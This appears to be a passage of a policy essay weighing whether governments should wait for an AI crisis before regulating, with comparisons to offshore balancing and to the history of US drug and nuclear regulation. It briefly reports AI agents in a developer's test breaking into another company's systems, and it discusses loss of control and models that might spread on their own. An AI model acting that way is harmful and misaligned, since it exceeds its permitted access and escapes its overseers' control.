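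They also argue that a US presence prevents some crises, because Washington can use its alliances to restrain its partners as well as deter its enemies. Layne had already answered a version of this argument. He lists ten periods of great-power war in Europe since American independence. The United States fought in three of them, and he thinks it could safely have stayed out of at least two. If deterrence fails, troops stationed in the region as insurance against war bring their country into the fighting from the first day.

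Having the means to intervene may also make a government more likely to do so. Brooks and colleagues concede that a global military presence creates more opportunities to use force. But they calculate that the Iraq war alone accounted for 67% of the casualties and 64% of the budget costs of all the wars the United States had fought since 1990, and they doubt that deep engagement makes another such war inevitable. They add that a force kept at a distance brings the same temptation. Similarly, a government that creates emergency powers for an AI crisis can also use them when there isn't one.

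### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

The comparison is closest on preparation. Mearsheimer and Walt think it may occasionally make sense for an outside power to keep intelligence facilities and equipment abroad, even while local powers take the lead against a rising state. For AI, the equivalent would be testers with security clearances, enough computing power to run a supplied model, and a legal power to suspend it. Without these, a government that stays out until a crisis may be unable to do much when one comes.

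Posen's worry about allies who rely on American protection may also apply to AI developers. If they expect CAISI to find the dangers in their models, they may spend less on looking for them. A government could reduce this risk by making developers pay for tests and holding them responsible for any dangers that officials miss.

The clearest difference is legal authority. The United States can pass a law requiring a company in San Francisco to report on its models, and can inspect and fine that company long before an emergency. It cannot order a foreign government to report on its army. Overseeing companies also costs far less than keeping an army abroad, so a government saves much less of its own money by staying out. Most of the benefits of staying out go to developers, which avoid paperwork and delays, and to their customers, who get new models sooner.

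An offshore balancer also relies on local rivals to check each other. A would-be hegemon's neighbours are likely to be its first victims, so they have a strong reason to resist it. A rival AI company has less reason to stop a dangerous project and no lawful means of doing so. It can offer a safer product, but it may instead move faster or take similar risks itself. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released something similar.

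Customers, insurers, courts and potential victims are more like the regional powers. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But Hugging Face could act only once the agents were in its systems, and it had no power over the tests that led to the intrusion.

The most serious difference is warning time. Mearsheimer and Walt assume that the United States would see a potential hegemon coming, because a country needs many years to become strong enough to dominate its region. But METR's time horizon for frontier models now doubles in under four months, and a developer may use a new model internally before outsiders know it exists. A government could still wait for a crisis, but it would need much better information than an offshore balancer and would have far less time to act on it.

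### Hands-off and light-touch approaches

Under a hands-off policy, officials would learn about AI from public information and court cases. They would act after someone was harmed, using general laws on liability, fraud and computer crime. They would consider rules specific to AI only if those laws had clearly failed. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock accept part of the argument for this policy, agreeing that developers have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe because it would ruin their reputations and bring in regulators.

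Winter and Bullock answer that competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, and that markets deal badly with harms to people outside the transaction. The threat of lawsuits is also weaker when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, its victims could recover at most about a tenth of their losses, so the company would have too little financial reason to prevent the rest.

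US federal policy was largely hands-off after January 2025, although CAISI kept testing models that companies volunteered. The government then used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline. A government with few powers designed for AI can therefore still intervene abruptly, but companies and their customers have little idea beforehand what would prompt it to.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from AI, analyses a slightly more active policy. In its "Light-Touch" scenario, which is similar to the world of 2025, private companies continue development and the government intervenes little. The paper lists as advantages that this approach brings economic benefits quickly, provokes other countries less and is easy to implement because it is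 already the default.

Barnett and Scher nevertheless call the scenario "extremely unsafe". They rate the risks of misuse and of losing control of AI as high, and the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime as medium. These ratings are their own judgements and start from the view that extinction is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They also think the policy cannot last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. This would lead governments to become more involved, even if they had not planned to.

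Barnett and Scher would prefer governments to start building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work around the world. This resembles crisis-triggered engagement, since governments would build the capacity first and use it later, when there was enough political will. However, Barnett and Scher expect a halt to be necessary and think it might have to last for decades, whereas an offshore balancer hopes never to have to intervene.

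### Private verification

Under Dean Ball's 2025 framework for private governance, the government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify AI developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The government would monitor the certifiers more closely than the models. It would step in if a certifier failed to do its job, and could revoke that certifier's licence.

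Ball's proposal would create the equivalent of the local powers in the foreign-policy analogy, which the AI industry lacks. Private bodies could hire experts at market salaries and update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law. But developers would choose their certifier, so certifiers might compete by being lenient, and the government would need enough expertise of its own to notice. The liability protection might also attract few developers if they thought courts were unlikely to hold them responsible anyway, and a developer with something to hide could choose not to take part.

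### Resilience without extraordinary powers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who see AI as a "normal" technology, want governments to focus on making society harder to damage. That could mean fixing vulnerable hospital software sooner or improving the detection of new diseases. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release.

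The essay describes an intervention as more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the case for it must be. A government following this approach would fund resilience now and restrict developers only with good evidence of danger, preferably after ruling out milder measures.

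The June 2026 order against Fable 5 had all three features. Commerce acted on a feared misuse, restricted the company that made the tool, and did so by private letter. An Illinois-style audit requirement scores much lower, because a legislature passed it in the ordinary way and it does not stop anyone from releasing a model. The essay also put a federal plan for voluntary tests, then only a rumour, fairly low on the scale, and suggested that such tests could give defenders time to prepare.

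Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument against stronger controls is that they would delay adversaries only briefly. They say adversaries can match the most capable models within months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones, and keep extending the restrictions as AI improved.

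The point about bottlenecks is too strong for training, which depends on chips from very few suppliers, but it is much more convincing once someone has published a model's weights. Barnett and Scher raise a different objection, that some technologies are far easier to use as weapons than to defend against, and they give biology as their example. If they are right, spending on resilience could make a pandemic less deadly but might not keep up with the attackers.

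The essay's case for resilience is also mainly about malicious users. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's own agents broke in during one of its tests, with no malicious user involved. The developer was directly responsible, and the harm had already happened. By the essay's criteria, ordering OpenAI to suspend those tests would have been much less extraordinary than taking Fable 5 away from the public.

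### Build capacity now, regulate later

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments prepare to regulate AI without yet committing to it. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it. They also assume some regulation will eventually be necessary, and that institutions take so long to build that a government that waits for certainty may start too late.

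Winter and Bullock's list of preparations includes reporting duties, protected channels for whistleblowers and ways for allied governments to share information. Agencies would be able to test models before release and update legal definitions quickly. The government would also publish voluntary security standards to help developers protect their model weights. Winter and Bullock prefer this to strict precautionary rules, which they think could drive development abroad and would have to target risks that nobody yet understands.

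The lead-time formula from the discussion of triggers shows why early preparation could matter. Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every four months, and a government needs two years to pass a law, hire experts and get them security clearances. If it starts only after a warning, the warning has to come when the capability is at about 1.6% of the dangerous level. If the staff and powers are already in place and a response takes three months, the warning can come at about 59%. By then, officials would know much more about whether the danger was real.

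The public cost could be modest. By the Federation of American Scientists' highest estimates, setting up an expanded CAISI and running it for five years would cost about $1.05 billion. For a crisis costing $100 billion, as in the earlier examples, this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the crisis over those five years by about one percentage point. The other items on Winter and Bullock's list would cost extra.

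Winter and Bullock also say that their measures would place only negligible burdens on companies. That is plausible for whistleblower channels and voluntary standards, but less so for testing, because some of the tests they list are mandatory. If a test delayed a release by several weeks, the developer could lose much of the period in which it recovers its training costs. A government could avoid this by testing models alongside the developer's own work, though it would need earlier access.

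Radical optionality has no precise trigger for moving from preparation to regulation. The government acts when the need for regulation becomes clear. Posen left his trigger similarly open, but officials can usually see an army growing. The evidence on AI may remain ambiguous until very late, and companies that oppose regulation can always say that the need isn't clear yet. A government that adopted radical optionality would still have to choose some of the thresholds described earlier.

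Winter and Bullock think optimists and pessimists about AI should both support building this capacity, even if they later disagree about how to use it. An optimist could object that having the capacity makes intervention more likely, much as critics of deep engagement argue that having a large army does. Narayanan and Kapoor have a related worry about government powers that keep growing. Congress could partly address this objection by funding testers and reporting systems now, while requiring officials to get separate approval before they stop a release.

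### Gradual control and state-run projects

"Soft nationalization" means a state gains control of AI companies step by step without buying them. It might require contractors to follow security rules, require clearances for key staff, ask to see models before release and then set conditions on who may use them. Each step gives officials more information and makes the next one easier. Control grows as AI becomes more important to the state, not in response to a single trigger. Barnett and Scher expect the light-touch world to develop in roughly this direction.

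The settlement over Fable 5 can be read as one such step, because Anthropic's commitments extend to its later models and Commerce can reimpose the controls. Anthropic kept its independence and may have thought the arrangement sensible, but the episode left the government with a larger role.

Under crisis-triggered engagement, by contrast, the government withdraws when the danger has passed. Mearsheimer and Walt want American forces to return offshore once local states can manage again. To do the same with AI, a government would need to decide beforehand what ends an intervention. For example, an emergency order could expire after 60 days, along with any commitments the company made to get it lifted. Without such limits, a series of brief interventions could produce the same permanent control as soft nationalization.

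A state-run project goes much further. Winter and Bullock summarise a 2024 proposal by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that the US government should eventually ban private companies from working on transformative AI and run an "AGI Manhattan Project". Barnett and Scher analyse a similar "US National Project", in which the government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. A government would take this step if it judged the technology too dangerous or too valuable to leave to companies. It would have to decide before a company or a rival country builds it.

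Barnett and Scher think a single project could apply the same safeguards to all its work and keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, so they rate the risk of misuse as low. They rate the risks of war, a lasting bad regime and losing control of the AI as high. The project would have to stay ahead of other countries without provoking them into war or sabotage, keep its AI under control, and prevent its own leaders from using the technology to seize power. They want any such project to be able to recognise when its strategy has become too dangerous, and to have a plan for changing course.

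A national project would give officials better access than any other approach here, though project staff could still hide bad news from them. But the government would also be judging its own work. A regulator can order a company to stop, whereas the head of a national project would have to stop work in which the government had invested its money and reputation.

### How the positions compare

| Position | What government observes | When it acts | What it must build beforehand |
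|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Public information and court cases | After harm, under general laws | Nothing specific to AI |
| Light touch | Mostly what companies choose to share | When AI becomes important to the army or economy | Very little |
| Off Switch and halt | Chips, data centres and AI work worldwide | When there is enough political will for a halt | International monitoring and means of enforcement |
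| Private verification | The work of licensed certifiers | When a certifier fails | A licensing body and a law on liability |
| Resilience | Actual harms and weak points in society's defences | Strengthens defences now; restricts developers only on strong evidence | Better defences and a government able to maintain them |
| Radical optionality | Reports, whistleblowers, tests and allies' information | When the need for regulation becomes clear | Expert staff, secure channels and flexible legal powers |
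| Soft nationalization | More of each company's work over time | In steps, as AI's importance to the state grows | Contracts, security rules and cleared staff |
| State-run project | Its own project from inside, and rivals through intelligence | Before a company or rival state gains a decisive lead | Secure sites, chips, researchers and a plan for stopping |

Several of these positions are compatible. A government could strengthen hospital software, license private certifiers and build up CAISI at the same time, and the certifiers' audits would give CAISI some of the information it needs. The main disagreement is over the power to stop a developer. Narayanan and Kapoor would require officials to meet a high standard of evidence before using it, Winter and Bullock would set up the institutions in advance, and Barnett and Scher would extend it to every country.

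Staying out until a crisis is probably closest to radical optionality, because the hands-off and light-touch approaches would leave a government with few tools when the crisis came. The government would still have to pay for testers who might work for years without stopping anything. The Rapid Deployment Force had a similar problem, since it was most useful in an emergency that might never happen. After a few quiet years, a legislature looking for savings could easily cut such a team, and the government would become hands-off without deciding to.

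## Costs and benefits of waiting

A government that delays regulating frontier AI gets more time to learn about the dangers, but developers also get more time to build systems that the government may later be unable to control. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much officials would learn and how much of what happens in the meantime they could undo.

### What governments could gain by waiting

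Early rules can easily measure the wrong thing. Officials who chose compute thresholds in 2023 didn't know that reasoning models would soon perform well with less training compute. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* finds a similar weakness in most current preparations, which rely on a fairly small number of threat models and assume that officials can identify and rank new dangers before they do harm. A government that waits can fit its rules to harms that have occurred. Legislators writing rules in 2024 would probably have concentrated on misuse by customers, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a developer's own test.

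Waiting doesn't produce better information by itself, so a government that waits without paying anyone to investigate may know little more at the end. According to the Institute for Progress, evidence was still limited in August 2026 on whether AI's growing share of AI research was speeding up progress. By November the evidence was much better, because Anthropic had let METR measure its progress from inside the company.

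Waiting to regulate also lets useful systems spread sooner. The benefits that regulation prevents are hard to count because nobody can identify the people who would have received them. Hooper and Henderson (2024) make this argument about medicine in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, saying that myths about how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, led the agency to obstruct many beneficial drugs for decades.

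New rules can favour large companies, which can more easily pay for lawyers and auditors. Some evidence comes from the GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect in 2018. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that websites used fewer outside vendors afterwards, and that concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly benefiting companies such as Facebook and Google. Another study attributed the disappearance of a third of the apps in Google's store to the law. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) disputes this, arguing that the study measured Google's removals of apps instead.

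Frontier AI laws will probably disadvantage small companies less than the GDPR did, because most small companies fall below the laws' thresholds. Waiting could make regulatory capture worse. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political and economic power as they grow, so a legislature that acts later may face stronger lobbying.

Finally, a government that stays out might leave its executive with less power. AI as Normal Technology points out that nuclear weapons controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but governments did not have to rebuild them every few years. It argues that AI controls would constantly erode as capabilities spread, and that the next powerful digital technology would prompt the same demands for control. The essay therefore expects such controls to permanently expand state power over what people can build, publish and research. This is a serious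 objection to strong controls, but the lack of an AI law did not prevent the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models.

### Compliance costs

Frontier AI laws are so new that estimates of their cost are still forecasts. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could be up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. €400,000 would be 20% of the budget for a €2 million system but 0.04% for a €1 billion one.

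The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that, for general-purpose models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, even the strictest requirements then under discussion would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. At the upper figure, the developer of a $1 billion model would pay $13.4 million. The Future Society used the estimate to argue for stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer a low number, although it describes its assumptions as very conservative.

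Forecasts like these can be wrong by a large factor. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* reports that official economists used scenarios in which California's rules on automated decision-making, which are not aimed at frontier developers, covered from 13,082 to 52,326 businesses. Public costs are uncertain too. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed commission to oversee certain frontier developers would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover.

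A delayed release would usually cost a frontier developer far more than paperwork would. The economic case for waiting is therefore fairly weak when a government is considering reporting duties, and much stronger when it is considering powers to delay a release.

### How the window could close

Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines whether governments could still restrain AI later if they decided that further development was too dangerous. In the plan it considers, countries would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that undermines the threshold, and check that other countries did the same. The plan focuses on training because a dangerous model, once it exists, can run on a few chips almost anywhere.

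Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose this option and rates how reversible each one is.

| What could go wrong | Reversibility | Evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can't track existing chips | Difficult | Smuggling and legal sales spread chips; states may stockpile them before a ban |
| Governments can't track new chips | Difficult | Few factories make them today, but the equipment could spread |
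| Owners get around chip monitoring | Reversible | Monitoring tools are still early prototypes |
| Developers train across many small sites | Difficult | Large and small developers keep publishing better methods |
| Better algorithms reduce the compute needed | Almost impossible | The requirement falls 3 to 60 times a year |
| New methods make thresholds obsolete | Almost impossible | Reasoning models already improve by running longer; bigger changes are speculative |
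| Limits on research fail | Difficult | Researchers could move abroad, or AI could do the research |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
| Someone releases or steals such a model | Almost impossible | Its weights would probably run on unmonitored chips |
| A dangerous model spreads on its own | Almost impossible | Even shutting down the internet might not stop it |
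| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult | Investors in data centres already assume further progress |
| AI companies gain influence | Reversible | Companies lobby, and one apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics |
| States refuse inspections | Reversible | The US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust |
| Nobody enforces the rules | Reversible | Leaders may be unwilling to use force |
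| World politics changes | Difficult | A US–China war or more AI powers would make agreement harder |

These problems also make each other worse. The paper lists eight of them as possible direct causes of someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. If chip monitoring fails, for example, a developer could secretly carry out a banned training run. Governments could then repair the monitoring but couldn't get rid of the model. Even an honest developer that deleted its model would struggle to prove it, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and saves more copies as it runs.

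The speed of algorithmic progress gives a rough idea of how long governments might still be able to detect dangerous training by monitoring chips. Suppose a dangerous model needs 16,000 H100s to train today, and governments leave groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored. Training becomes possible on an unmonitored group once the compute requirement falls a thousandfold. That would take more than six years if the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, but only about 20 months if it fell by a factor of 60 each year.

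Chip smuggling and better training methods are well documented, but the reversibility ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and models that spread by themselves are still hypothetical. Some facts favour governments. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and so few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier that recruiting them into a secret project would be hard to hide. Barnett accepts that his measures matter less to a government that would settle for liability law or company reports.

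His recommendations cost much less than a halt. He wants governments to track chips and steer small buyers towards renting computing instead of owning it. They should also limit exports of chipmaking equipment, fund monitoring technology, require developers to report their models' capabilities, and share information with rivals. These steps would mostly preserve the hardware and political conditions needed for a later halt. All five problems that he rates almost impossible to reverse concern algorithms or models, and none of his recommendations would stop those directly. Capability reports could at best help officials decide when to impose a halt. A government that followed all his advice could therefore still lose the option of a halt if it waited too long.

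### Whether a warning would come, and what it would change

Supporters of crisis-triggered engagement often hope that a limited disaster will alert everyone before a much worse one. Barnett sees no reliable warning sign that would come before a point of no return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that even an obvious disaster might not slow developers down. In its model of a winner-takes-all race, a catastrophe harms everyone equally, whoever causes it. Learning that the catastrophe would be worse than expected makes winning less attractive, but it makes losing to a rival less attractive by the same amount, so the race continues.

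A warning can even speed up the race if each developer trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a developer puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it builds the system and 20% if its rival does. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100 units, letting the rival go first adds 10 units of expected loss. If a warning convinces the developer that the loss would be 1,000 units, the added expected loss rises to 100, giving it a stronger reason to build the system first. In this model, a warning helps only if it changes the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable. Companies don't always behave like the players in the model. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, though it resumed its largest run within weeks.

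A disaster could also produce bad laws. The Institute for Progress worries that governments under pressure would adopt ill-considered measures such as a broad ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also keep people from using AI for other things. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expects a furious public to see interference with AI companies as desirable in itself. The typical legislator in the debate would also know much less about AI than those who work on it now. Wiblin, who wants AI development to slow down, advises drafting good legislation before the crisis.

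Even then, Congress may lack the votes to override a veto by President Trump, which would take 290 in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin guesses that getting enough votes for an override would take a shock at least as big as the Hugging Face attack.

### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

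US drug law is an example of how a crisis can trigger regulation. In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company had tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for safety, and no law required it to. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 105 people according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995), or 107 according to an FDA chronology.

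The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October and sent almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. With state and local officials, they recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons. The other six or so had caused all the deaths, so at the same rate the recovered elixir could have killed about 4,000 more people. But the FDA had no power to seize a drug for being dangerous. It relied on a charge of misbranding, because the word "elixir" wrongly implied that the product contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no legal authority to recover it.

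President Roosevelt signed a law on 25 June 1938, just over eight months after the FDA heard of the deaths, that required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. It also gave the FDA the power to inspect factories and seek injunctions. Congress could move this quickly because a bill already existed. According to FDA's *Part II*, the bill had been stalled for five years, and the agency had spent some of that time exhibiting harmful products that were legal under the old law. The disaster got the bill passed and also changed its drug provisions. The case for waiting is that the final law therefore probably fitted the harm better than a law passed in 1936 would have, but more than 100 people died because of the delay.

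The 1938 law helped protect the United States from thalidomide, though only just. A manufacturer could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days, and WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that the agency had seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all applications. Kelsey, one of the reviewers, asked thalidomide's US distributor for better evidence because she thought the company hadn't shown the drug was safe, not necessarily because she thought it was unsafe. Thousands of babies in Europe were born with defects, compared with 12 known victims in the United States. Hooper and Henderson point out that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when its effects came to light, and had not yet rejected it, as is commonly believed. The protection therefore came from having to wait for approval.

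OpenAI's proposal for mandatory CAISI testing has the same weakness as the 60-day rule, since a missed deadline would let the model through.

Congress again had a bill ready. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* traces it to the hearings on drug prices that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959. The German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in November 1961, but the drug did not become a national scandal in the United States until July 1962. The FDA dates the decisive news reports to 15 July, and President Kennedy signed the bill into law 87 days later. According to FDA records, the law ended the automatic approval of drugs after 60 days and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide's main problem was safety, so the effectiveness requirement owed more to the existing bill than to the disaster.

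### Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry had a warning before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and misleading instruments led operators to cut back emergency cooling. They realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged it to alert other plants, but the operators at Three Mile Island never got the warning. They made the same mistake after a similar valve failure, and about half the reactor core melted.

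A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny reported seven months after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paused new operating licences and then ordered changes to operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. It also expanded its resident inspector programme, which had started before the accident. Before the end of 1979, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Congress didn't have to create a regulator first, because the NRC already had staff who understood reactors and the power to change licence conditions.

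But the NRC had also known about the Davis-Besse incident and failed to see what it meant for other plants. An expert regulator can respond quickly after an accident but miss the warning before it, much as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026.

### How often disasters lead to law

All three cases ended in reform, which makes them a biased sample. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says scholars commonly hold that new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. Such accounts usually start from a law and look back for the disaster that prompted it, so they leave out disasters that led to no new law.

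The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and which the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effects on policy differed greatly. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Hurricanes had less effect, partly because few organised groups were pressing for better policy. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident got enormous attention but led to little legislation, because supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already so divided. Birkland's research suggests that a disaster is more likely to change the law if organised groups already agree on what they want, though it doesn't provide a percentage that could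 be applied to AI.

AI policy has organised groups and several draft bills, but no such agreement. By the November midterms, about four months after the Hugging Face attack, Congress had not passed a law comparable to the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. The attack killed no one, so it was a weaker test than either drug disaster.

The comparison with AI has other limits. Doctors could see that their patients were dying, and the American Medical Association's laboratory could identify the poison from a sample. Outsiders may not know that an internal AI model caused the harm, and may have no sample of it to test. Inspectors could collect nearly all the elixir, but nobody can collect all the copies of a published model. Above all, the drug disasters were limited enough for the country to learn from them. Drug law took two disasters and 25 years to reach its 1962 form, and a government could not count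 on a second chance after a much larger AI disaster.

### Building capacity first

A government could build the ability to respond now and leave most rules for later, as radical optionality proposes. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that, well before a model crosses a threshold, states need to know who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends emergency plans for job losses, geopolitical instability and loss of control, because self-accelerating AI progress would leave much less time to adapt.

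The Institute for Progress offers five criteria for choosing measures that a government is unlikely to regret. A measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
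5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Fist and colleagues say they chose such strict criteria partly because government regulation might be counterproductive. Confidential incident reports do well on most of the criteria because they are inexpensive and don't delay releases. They do less well on the fourth criterion because careful companies find more to report. A mandatory test before every release would probably fail the second criterion.

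The institute's main proposal for building capacity is to give CAISI at least 184 staff and $84 million a year, though it says that managing a response to automated AI research would probably take substantially more. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. OpenAI's search of its own records for incidents would cost over $180 million if it continued for a year at the daily rate the company gave, more than twice the institute's figure.

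The institute considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place its own staff inside frontier companies. Having staff inside the companies would go beyond outside monitoring and give officials the kind of access METR had at Anthropic.

Critics can reasonably object that officials will use emergency powers in ordinary times. The institute's plan shows how this could happen, because CAISI would inform export controls on frontier AI products, which officials used to suspend Fable 5. A better-informed CAISI might have advised against the suspension, or its findings might have made the order easier to defend. Its advice would be a stronger safeguard if officials had to publish a summary of it whenever they restricted a model.

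*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also proposes safeguards against the government's own use of AI. They include AI tools that help the branches of government check one another, public information about the systems officials use, and timely access to AI for citizens to detect and contest abuses. These safeguards would help only if the government adopted them before the emergency, when it would have less reason to resist them.

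Building capacity without any new powers would avoid the objection, but officials could then find a danger and have no direct power to act on it. In the elixir case, the FDA had the staff to find the bottles but could seize them only because of a word on the label. In June 2026, Commerce similarly had to present a worry about a jailbreak as an export problem. A power to order short suspensions, subject to review, would give officials less reason to stretch other laws. AI as Normal Technology opposes most such powers but agrees that preparation can't wait, warning that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience now may be forced into measures that are "more onerous and less effective".
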